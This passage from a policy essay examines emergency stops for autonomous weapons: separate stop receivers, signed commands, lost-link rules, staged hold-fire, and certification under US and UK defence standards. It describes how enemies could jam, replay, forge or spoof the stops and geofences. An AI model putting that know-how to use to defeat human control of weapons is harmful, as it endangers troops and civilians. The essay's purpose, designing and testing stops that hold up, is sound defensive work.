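- The operator's abort should be separate from the AI software, and may need its own command path so that one failure can't block both.
- If the system unexpectedly loses communications for a set time, it should go to a safe state.
- If one member of a group fails to obey a stop sent to the whole group, the operator must be able to abort it individually.
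- Everyone should treat the system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state.

The guide gives no value for the set time and no failure rate for the abort. It calls for the operator to be able to abort a mission, but only where this is "appropriate and feasible". The guide predates the 2023 directive. It describes its precepts as recommendations that should influence a design without dictating it.

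Its biggest weakness is that it defines a safe state in two ways. In the glossary, a safe state means the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. A munition in flight probably has no such state, because it can always fall on someone. In the main text, a safe state means the risk is acceptable for the mode and surroundings, so "weapons armed" can count as safe, "except to the enemy", while the system is engaging a target. A contractor could use this second definition to argue that a weapon had aborted safely while it was still armed. A contract should therefore name the required end state for each phase of a mission, such as "firing power off and barrel at maximum elevation".

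### An independent channel

The civilian practice of giving the emergency stop its own equipment would work well on weapons, because a radio receiver can be tiny. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019), written for a competition in underground spaces, describes one that weighs nine grams. Weight is therefore a weak reason to omit a separate receiver, except on the smallest drones.

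But DARPA's receiver is independent of the robot only until the signal arrives. The receiver then changes the voltage on one pin, and the robot's own equipment has to detect the change and stop the robot. If that equipment freezes, the stop may fail even though the receiver is working. The *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report*, from a team called ART, describes an older design that avoided this problem by using a purely mechanical emergency stop with no software in the loop. On a turret, the equivalent would be a receiver that opens the firing circuit directly.

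An enemy can defeat separate stop equipment without breaking it. An enemy who captured one drone would learn which frequencies the stop receiver uses, and a broad jammer could block both the control link and the stop channel. Moving the stop to a distant frequency band or a satellite link forces the enemy to jam more, but requires another antenna. The extra receiver also gives an attacker another way into the weapon's systems, so it should be able to stop the weapon but never to fire or steer it.

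### One action, and who may take it

Anyone can trigger the emergency stop on a factory machine with one press. In an example from the Department of Defense guide, a kill switch instead requires two independent actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental use. An accidental press that would only interrupt production in a factory could crash an aircraft or leave troops without cover. The second action may take only a second, but the munition in the earlier example travels 28 metres in that time.

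A better compromise may be to require more actions for commands with more serious consequences. One press could make the weapon hold fire, which an operator can easily undo, while crashing or destroying it would take two.

The larger difference is that a weapon can't accept a stop command from just anyone. Under the guide's precepts, a system should accept commands only from whoever is authorised to control it at the time and reject any that are invalid. A computer can sign and check a command in a fraction of a second, so most of the delay comes from people. If the only operator with the right login is in another room, a stop that would otherwise take one second may take 30. An operator who logs in before the mission can still stop the weapon with a single press, but a soldier standing beside it may not be able to, and civilians nearby can't.

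Someone who can forge a stop command can disarm the weapon. Encryption alone doesn't prevent an enemy from recording a genuine command and resending it later. The usual defence is to include a counter or time stamp in each command so that the receiver can reject old ones. The guide recommends considering a time limit for every safety-significant command, but the weapon might then reject a genuine stop command delayed by a bad link. The limit should be longer for stopping than for firing, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unnecessary shot.

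### Shared stops

DARPA's competition rules require each team to be able to bring all its robots in radio range to a standstill within 60 seconds. A commander would want a similar command for a swarm of drones whose shared software had developed a fault. Sending the command to hundreds of drones separately could take too long.

The same command would be the most valuable for an enemy to forge. If 200 drones accept a stop signed with one secret key, anyone who extracts that key from a captured drone can stop the other 199. The receivers in the 2019 competition used a different key for each team, so a stolen key could stop all of one team's robots but no other team's.

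Digital signatures on stop commands can prevent an enemy from using a captured drone's key to stop the rest. Each drone needs only a public key to check a signature, while the commander keeps the secret key for signing. An enemy could still steal the secret key from the command post or trick an operator into using it. Dividing the drones into groups with different signing keys would limit the damage. With ten groups of 20, an enemy with one stolen key could stop only a tenth of the force, but the commander would have to send ten commands to stop everything.

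### Engagements faster than a person

Some weapons act too quickly for a human stop to prevent the harm. If a defensive gun fires 50 rounds a second and its operator takes three seconds to recognise that it is shooting at a friendly aircraft, it will have fired 150 rounds before the operator presses the stop. That is probably too late to save the aircraft, though it might save a second one.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons of this kind from its special review by senior officials. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. These systems may select only materiel targets, such as missiles, and still need approval through the normal procedures. Limiting targets to materiel removes many dangers, but a friendly aircraft is also materiel and may have a crew inside.

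Where people react too slowly, machine designers rely on guards and automatic protective stops, and weapons can have equivalents of both. The Department of Defense guide recommends hard or soft limits that keep a weapon from pointing into areas where it must not fire. A metal block that keeps a gun from turning towards its own ship's bridge works much like a fixed guard. Jamming can't disable the block, but an enemy who learns which direction it covers may attack from there.

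The guide also recommends "deterministic checkpoints", points at which an operator or a simple, predictable program checks what the autonomous software plans to do. For example, the program might block any shot at an object slower than a missile. Such a program can act within milliseconds, and engineers can test a simple rule more thoroughly than a learned one. But an enemy who discovered the rule could build a slower missile, and decoys could fool the sensors the checkpoint depends on.

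### Priority, latching and restart

A stop on a weapon, as on a machine, should override every function except those that keep people safe. It should override target selection and firing, but not the flight controls or a timer that makes the warhead harmless. If two authorised people send conflicting orders, the order to stop should take priority.

If a stop command overrides all other commands, a forged one does too. A designer can reduce the damage from a forgery by limiting what the command does. If the command only makes an armed aircraft hold fire, an enemy who forges it gains a pause in the firing, but if it also cuts the engine, the forgery brings down the aircraft.

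Latching has the same drawback, because a forged message lasting a fraction of a second could disable a weapon for the rest of its mission. Nobody can reset a munition by hand when it is 300 metres up, so if a stop can only be released at the weapon, using it means losing the munition. It would be more practical to let the operator release a hold-fire order remotely, with stronger authentication than was needed to issue it. A weapon that lost firing power because of a fault could stay disabled until someone inspected it.

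A latch must also survive a loss of power. The 2019 DARPA receiver stays in the stopped condition until someone resets it, but switching the robot off and on also returns it to normal running. This suits an engineer preparing for the next run, but on a battlefield a damaged battery connection could briefly interrupt the power and clear the stop. The Department of Defense guide recommends that a system always start up in a safe state, which would prevent this if the safe state included no firing power.

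The rule against automatic restart probably needs the fewest changes to work on a weapon. A weapon that stopped because it lost its link shouldn't resume an attack merely because the link returns, since its target may have moved away and civilians may have arrived. The guide also recommends considering limits on how many undelivered messages stay valid and for how long. Without such limits, a fire command could wait in a queue during an outage and reach the weapon minutes later. An enemy can exploit the restart rule only by keeping the link jammed after the stop, which prevents the operator from re-enabling the weapon.

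### When the signal disappears

If a weapon stopped whenever it lost its signal, as a radio-controlled machine does, an enemy could stop it with a jammer. The enemy would not need a secret key or knowledge of the command format, and jamming may affect every weapon in range at once, much as the San Francisco blackout stalled many Waymo cars.

The receivers on DARPA's underground robots, by contrast, signalled a stop only after receiving a command, so a robot that lost contact kept going. Radio works badly in tunnels, and a robot that stopped whenever it lost contact might not have got far. This choice was reasonable because the stop was mainly meant to let staff collect the robots safely after a run. If a weapon followed the same rule, a jammer could prevent anyone from stopping it.

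A regular "all is well" signal also reveals where its transmitter is. Troops may need to turn off their radios to hide from the enemy, and a weapon that stopped whenever they did would be of little use. The Department of Defense guide therefore recommends that systems be able to distinguish a planned loss of communications from an unexpected one. An operator could program a period of radio silence into the weapon before launch, and the weapon would stop after any other long silence.

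### When stopping is worth the cost

A designer can decide whether a weapon should stop on a lost link by comparing the expected costs of stopping and continuing. Stopping is better when

(a + s) × M < (a + c) × q × H

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is the chance of losing the link by accident during a mission.
- *s* is the chance that the enemy jams a weapon known to stop when it loses its link, and *c* is the chance if it is known to continue.
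- *M* is the cost of a mission that ends early.
- *q* is the chance that a weapon that continues without a link makes a wrongful attack that its operator would have prevented.
- *H* is the cost of that attack.

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that accidental loss and jamming don't happen on the same mission, that stopping itself hurts nobody, and that a wrongful attack is 100 times as bad as a lost mission. The accidental loss rate is 5 per cent throughout.

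| Case | *s* | *c* | *q* | *M* | Cost of stopping | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol without jamming | 0 | 0 | 2% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Same patrol against a jammer | 60% | 10% | 2% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Jammer, over a town | 60% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Jammer, but a stopped drone flies home for reuse | 60% | 10% | 2% | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Without jamming, stopping is better on this patrol. Against a jammer, the loss from stopping is more than twice the loss from continuing, mainly because the enemy jams more often when jamming works. Over a town, stopping is again better because a wrongful attack is more likely. In these examples, stopping is better when *q* is above 1 per cent without jamming, and above about 4.3 per cent with it.

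The last row matters most for design. Bringing the drone home reduces the loss from an unnecessary stop by 70 per cent, which makes stopping the better choice even against a jammer. An engineer can therefore change whether the drone should stop by improving the fallback, without knowing more about the enemy.

The calculation has serious limits. Nobody is likely to know *q* accurately before a war, and the value of *H* is a moral judgement as much as an estimate. The law of war forbids some attacks however serious the consequences of missing the target. The formula also treats each mission separately, although losing 100 drones together may be far worse than losing one drone 100 times. It leaves out the harm done if a stopped weapon falls on someone.

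The balance is different for the ship's gun, because ending its mission early may mean losing the ship. But its operators are on board and can control it by cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The lost-link problem is worst for weapons that travel far from their operators.

### Limits that work without a link

Designers can build some limits into the weapon itself. An operator might authorise it to attack for 20 minutes inside a marked area, after which it can't fire unless someone renews the permission. An enemy can't extend that permission by jamming the link. The Department of Defense guide recommends expiry times for the targets an operator has approved.

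Time limits also make brief jamming less useful. Suppose a drone's permission lasts ten minutes and a jammer affects a circle ten kilometres across. A drone crossing the middle at 28 metres per second needs about six minutes, so it leaves with time to renew its permission. A munition circling inside the jammed area would run out of time. But longer permissions also give a faulty weapon more time to attack, and ten minutes is long enough for one to hit a bus it has mistaken for an armoured vehicle.

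Area limits are easier to attack. DARPA requires the drones in its 2026 competition to stay inside a boundary that it normally sets with GPS coordinates. An enemy who uses false satellite signals to shift a drone's apparent position by a kilometre also shifts the boundary by a kilometre. A timer is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on those signals. At 28 metres per second in still air, a drone with a 20-minute limit can't attack anything more than about 34 kilometres from where it was when its permission began.

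Brettin and colleagues would limit remote driving to places where the car can stop adequately without its link to the remote driver, because they consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. A weapons designer could likewise assume that the link will fail and approve the weapon only for places where its behaviour without a link would be acceptable.

Roads rarely change during a car's journey, but a battlefield may change within an hour of launch. Refugees may have gathered in the field chosen for an emergency landing, or the enemy may have captured it. The Department of Defense guide recommends letting operators set alternative recovery points before or during a mission. Changing them in flight requires a working link, so the operator should load several before launch.

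### Stopping in stages

A weapon that loses its link doesn't have to choose between carrying on as before and shutting down. It could give up its abilities one at a time, starting with those that are most dangerous without supervision. A design for a reusable armed drone might look like this, with illustrative times:

| Time without a signal | What the drone may do |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Continue only attacks that a person has already approved |
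| 30 seconds | Hold fire, leave the target area and try to restore the link |
| 10 minutes, or when the battery runs low | Fly to a recovery point and disarm until someone inspects it |

Brief interference would then have little effect, and an enemy would have to keep jamming for half a minute to stop an approved attack. A determined enemy could do so, but running a powerful jammer for that long makes the jammer easier to find and destroy.

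Parts of this sequence are already in the Department of Defense guide. Its rule for unexpected communication failures resembles the one in the 2012 directive, which barred attacks on targets that an operator had not already chosen. The guide is less clear about an attack already in progress. In one of its examples, a drone has orders to return to base if it loses its link, and the link fails just after the operator tells it to fire. If communications return, the drone and its weapons should go to the "planned or expected state", but the example doesn't specify whether the drone should fire in the meantime. Designers of a staged stop have to decide this in advance. They could, for instance, make the drone cancel any fire command it has not carried out within two seconds.

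Stages help less with a munition that can't return. It can hold fire for a while, but it has to come down when its battery runs low, so its recovery point is the least harmful place to crash.

### Stops for people near the weapon

Troops working beside an armed ground robot may notice a problem before its distant operator does. A large red button on the robot, like the one in the 2026 DARPA rules, would let them stop it even with every radio jammed.

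An enemy soldier who can reach the button can probably also disable the robot with explosives or cut its cables, so being able to press the button adds little, provided that releasing it requires an authorised code. Without that requirement, the enemy could capture the robot, reset it and perhaps use it. The main remaining danger is sabotage that leaves no visible damage, which could be reduced by a radio alert to the operator whenever someone pressed the button.

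A stop button on a weapon is of little use if nobody can reach it safely, and a turret shooting in the wrong direction may kill anyone who tries. Short-range radio devices could let nearby troops stop the turret from behind cover, with codes that change every day in case the enemy captures a device. A jammer close to the turret could still block the signal. For testing and training, the Department of Defense guide already recommends considering whether several operators need the ability to cease fire.

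People near the robot also have to know that the stop has worked. DARPA's rules require visible feedback such as a red light, which at night would also show the enemy where the robot is. An infrared light or a message to the troops' radios would be more discreet, but civilians couldn't detect either one, so they would have no reliable way to tell whether the weapon had stopped.

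## Whether civilian ways of proving a stop could be used for weapons

Whoever approves a weapon needs evidence that its stop will work. The American military already checks new weapons in several ways, and some of these checks are stricter than those for a factory robot. But few of them require separate proof that the stop works.

### Hazards, boards and trials

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety. Under this standard, a programme lists the ways its system could cause unintended death, injury or damage. It gives each hazard a severity and a probability, which together determine whether the risk is rated high, serious, medium or low. Engineers should try to design the hazard out before they rely on safety devices, and treat warnings and training as a last resort.

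Suppose a reusable armed drone flies 500 missions in its lifetime, and its software begins a wrongful attack once in 1,000 missions. The operator always notices and orders a stop. An attack that continues could kill someone, so the severity is "catastrophic". The table uses the example probability bands from the standard's appendix, which a programme may change.

| How often the stop fails | Wrongful attacks per drone lifetime | Probability level | Risk | Who can accept it |
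|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (no stop) | 0.5 | Frequent | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| 1 in 20 | 0.025 | Probable | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | Remote | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000005 | Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |

Engineers can therefore use MIL-STD-882E to set a numerical target for a stop, although the standard doesn't require one. This risk falls from high to serious only if the drone's stop fails less than once in 500 attempts. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, but nobody represents the civilians who may be near it.

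The least reliable number in this example is the software's error rate. MIL-STD-882E states that the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine and can't be estimated from historical data, so it bases the amount of analysis and testing on how much control the software has and how much harm it could do. If software could kill someone and nothing can intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They may leave out the code analysis if another part of the system has to complete each command and independent, redundant mechanisms cover every hazardous condition. A well-separated stop could thus reduce the work needed to approve the rest of the weapon.

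Specialist boards check much of this work. The Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a rocket fired by accident on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* in 1967 and started a fire that killed 134 people. The board now examines software as well as explosives. Its members work for the armed forces but not for the programme under review.

Realistic trials come later. The director of operational test and evaluation approves the trial plans for major programmes and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The director can report that a weapon is unsuitable but can't prevent the defense department from buying it.

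### The two senior reviews

The Department of Defense directive requires two further approvals for some autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

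The first review covers the design and the test plans. Among other things, the officials must verify that the design follows the directive's rule on staying within the commander's limits. The second review covers results. Testers must have assessed the weapon's reliability against possible enemy action and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials also check that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions, but they don't have to check how often deactivation succeeds.

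Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Several kinds of operator-supervised defensive weapon are exempt too, including those that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking materiel targets. The department must document why it treats a weapon as exempt.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver leaves the directive's design and testing duties in place, but it has no expiry date, and nobody has to complete the waived reviews once the emergency is over.

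Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one, according to a DefenseScoop (2023) article on the department's silence about the reviews. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that any that did had received a waiver. No later count appears to be public.

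### Britain's safety cases

Britain relies more on written argument. Its Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case, as the new UN driving rules do. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds duties specific to AI. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need higher-level approval. The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety from inside the ministry but is separate from the organisations that buy and use the equipment.

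A safety case can help show that a weapon's stop works because it connects evidence that would otherwise be kept in separate files. For an armed drone, the claims might be that it holds fire within two seconds of a command, that it also holds fire after 30 seconds without a signal, and that no single fault can prevent both. A reviewer can then ask which test supports each claim and under what conditions the test was run.

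But a safety case can be done badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and an outside company had served as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the exercise as paperwork. Someone writing a safety case for a weapon that has already done well in combat could easily make the same mistake.

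The Pentagon could adopt safety cases without much difficulty. MIL-STD-882E already offers an optional report that summarises a system's hazards and remaining risks, and a contract could require the programme to add an argument about the stop. Secrecy isn't a serious obstacle, since reviewers with security clearance can read a classified case.

### A number that an enemy can't spoil

The military already uses numerical targets for fuzes and flight termination systems, so it could set one for the hardware of a stop. The problem is that the resulting number may describe only a small part of the risk. Suppose a stop fails at random once in 1,000 attempts. An enemy jams one mission in five, and the jamming blocks the stop command half the time. The total chance of failure is then approximately

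0.001 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.101

This is about 100 times the random failure rate. Better components would hardly reduce it, and the enemy could quickly raise it by buying more jammers.

A better requirement would separate the weapon's behaviour from the enemy's. For example:

- When a valid stop command reaches the receiver, the weapon must hold fire within one second in at least 999 cases out of 1,000.
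- When no valid signal arrives for 30 seconds, it must hold fire with the same reliability.

Jamming changes which of these requirements applies but doesn't invalidate either number. An enemy could still defeat the second requirement by imitating the operator's signal, so the weapon also needs a security requirement. This could describe the attacker the weapon must resist, as the IEC 62443 levels do for robots. For example, the attacker might have a captured drone and six months in a well-equipped laboratory. A security certificate would be valid only against the attacks testers had tried, and it should lapse when intelligence shows that the enemy has better capabilities.

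Realistic trials are expensive, and 20 successful ones support a reliability claim of only about 86 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Stops are easier to test repeatedly than warheads or flight termination systems, because testing a hold-fire command doesn't destroy anything. If a unit has 50 reusable drones and tests the stop on each one 60 times during ordinary training, it collects 3,000 results, just enough to support a claim of 99.9 per cent at the same confidence if no test fails. Those results would be little guide to how the stops perform under heat, damage or jamming that the training didn't include. But they would provide far more evidence than a few set-piece trials, and the testing could begin immediately.

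The directive already requires the under secretary for research to work with the department's chief AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for its AI principles, including the "governable" one. If the two offices have written a requirement for stopping a weapon, it doesn't appear to be public.

### An assessor from outside

Civilian practice varies on whether the approver must be independent of the manufacturer. A manufacturer can usually approve its own industrial robot, but under the 2026 UN driving rules, a national authority must approve a driverless vehicle in countries that use type approval. The American military falls somewhere between the two. Its safety boards and testing director are independent of the weapon's maker and the programme office, but they work for the department that is buying the weapon. The working group that supports the senior reviews consists only of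 federal employees and service members, so it excludes contractors and all other outsiders.

Secrecy makes outside assessment harder, but the United States has done it in a comparable field. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose staff have security clearances and examine plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The board publishes recommendations but can't order a plant to close. A similar body could examine the stops on autonomous weapons and publish a summary that left out details that would help someone jam them.

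The harder question is whether outsiders should be able to block a weapon during a war. An independent assessor could avoid it by judging only whether the stop met its stated target. Military leaders could still field a weapon whose stop missed the target, but they would have to accept the risk in writing and couldn't describe the stop as proven.

### Approving a weapon that changes every fortnight

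A weapon already needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved earlier. This is broader than most civilian rules, since a car doesn't normally need a new approval when other drivers change how they drive. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and a team in a hurry has an incentive to call its change small.

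For smaller changes after the initial operational trials, testers must check that critical safety features still work. An update can break a stop without changing its code. For example, new targeting software might use so much of a shared processor that the drone takes four seconds to act on a stop command instead of one. A programmer who reviewed only the changed lines would find nothing wrong with the stop.

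The obstacle is that weapons software can change faster than reviewers can approve it. If a drone team updates its software every two weeks, a three-month review of one version would end about six updates later. Putting the stop on a separate processor would help, because engineers could approve it once and then change the targeting software without repeating that review. They would still need an automatic test after every update to confirm that the two parts worked together.

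The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medical devices, lets a manufacturer describe in advance how it expects to change its AI software and how it will test each change. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. A weapons board could use similar plans to let developers improve how software recognizes an approved target, while requiring a new review before the software could attack a new kind of target.

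### Learning from stops that failed

The armed services investigate accidents and already have ways of keeping witness statements confidential, so that people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. They could extend this system to failed stops. But a failed stop may leave little evidence. A loitering munition destroys its own computer when it hits a target, and if jamming prevented the stop, it probably also prevented the munition from transmitting its records. A distant operator may never learn that the munition hit a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

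Investigators would also need to know how often stops succeed, because ten failures in 100 attempts would be alarming but ten in 100,000 might not be. The armed services could count stop commands, lost links and missions without publishing where the missions took place.

### The Senate's proposal

Congress may require some of these practices. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 that would put the existing review process into law. According to Arms Control Today, covered systems would need to allow human supervision and include "methods for intervention or termination". They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The testing office would have to ensure that the systems worked against "adaptive adversaries". A central repository would collect system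 failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository is probably the most useful part for improving stops. Near misses could include a drone that obeyed a stop command two seconds before impact, which a casualty count would leave out. The requirement for manual control is less convincing, because it doesn't help when a weapon has lost its link or acts too fast for people to intervene. The weapon's fail-safe state in these cases should be to hold fire or disarm, whether or not a person can take over.

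The committee took substantial parts of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The bill refers to the ability "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. As in the directive, the "or" means that a weapon people could watch but not stop might comply. The committee's version, as Arms Control Today summarised it, closes that gap by listing supervision separately from intervention or termination. Neither text appears to give a time limit or a failure rate for the stop.

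The bill has made slow progress. On 14 July a Senate motion to move towards debating it failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against when 60 were needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 23 July its supporters withdrew a motion to take it up, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later step. By mid-October the full House had passed its own bill, but Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still described the Senate's as the committee version. Later that month, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include safeguards.

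As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law, and the two chambers could still change or drop any of these provisions. An incident system may survive, since a draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### More work for a smaller testing office

The Senate text would give the testing office more work while the Pentagon is shrinking it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025, and the department's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approves the cut, the office may have to rely more heavily on tests that the services and manufacturers run themselves.

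Some authority over testing may also move closer to the users. The Senate bill would create a new command for drones and other autonomous systems with "some test and evaluation authorities", a committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026). Operators often know best how a stop fails in practice, so involving them could improve the tests. But a command that urgently wants more drones would not be neutral in judging whether they are ready.

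Hegseth is also pressing officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo dated 5 November required them to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. The rule is partly sensible, because troops can die while an official waits for another test. But officials who refuse a request now have to explain the decision to a body that wants these weapons approved. A fairer rule would also have them record the risks of approving a weapon, such as a stop that nobody has tested under jamming.

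After President Trump ordered Directive 3000.09 rewritten within 90 days, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a similar concern in a letter to Hegseth. He warned that compressed testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. If he is right, testing a stop against interference also protects the military's freedom to operate.

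### Should anyone certify these weapons?

Pentagon officials say they already have suitable rules. According to DoD ManTech, a department website, every weapon goes through extensive testing and review, and certain autonomous weapons also need senior approval. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This misdescribes the directive, which permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, provided that people exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force.

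Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, makes a better case. He told NOTUS that the drafters had meant the directive to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack their own side, but less reason to pay for a stop that mainly protects others or might prevent a successful attack. Horowitz himself favours a law that would secure people's central role in decisions to use force.

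Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 for "meaningful human certification". She thinks the usual demand for "meaningful human control" is too vague and places too much faith in people, who make serious targeting mistakes under stress. She would instead have designers show through rigorous testing that a weapon performs better than people in similar circumstances. This would give engineers something to measure, but the result would depend on which people and circumstances they chose for the comparison. Carmakers made a similar complaint about the "competent and careful human driver", a standard they said nobody could measure.

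Human Rights Watch and other groups want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons from targeting people. They object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, so a low error rate wouldn't satisfy them. They also have reason to worry that a safety certificate would make such weapons look respectable and help governments sell them.

A more technical objection is that tests can't fully cover learned behaviour. A weapon's software may recognise tanks correctly in 10,000 test images and still mistake a tractor with a long exhaust pipe for one. Testers can't list every scene the software will encounter, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the weapons it would still allow, it wants effective human supervision, as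 well as timely intervention and deactivation.

This objection is much stronger against certifying a whole weapon than against certifying its stop. Nobody can specify the right decision for every possible target in advance, but the right response to a valid stop command is known. If simple hardware cuts the firing power, testers can check the stop without understanding how the targeting software reached its decision. They can't check it this way if the stop depends on the weapon detecting its own mistakes, because the learned software that misidentified the tractor may also fail to detect the error.
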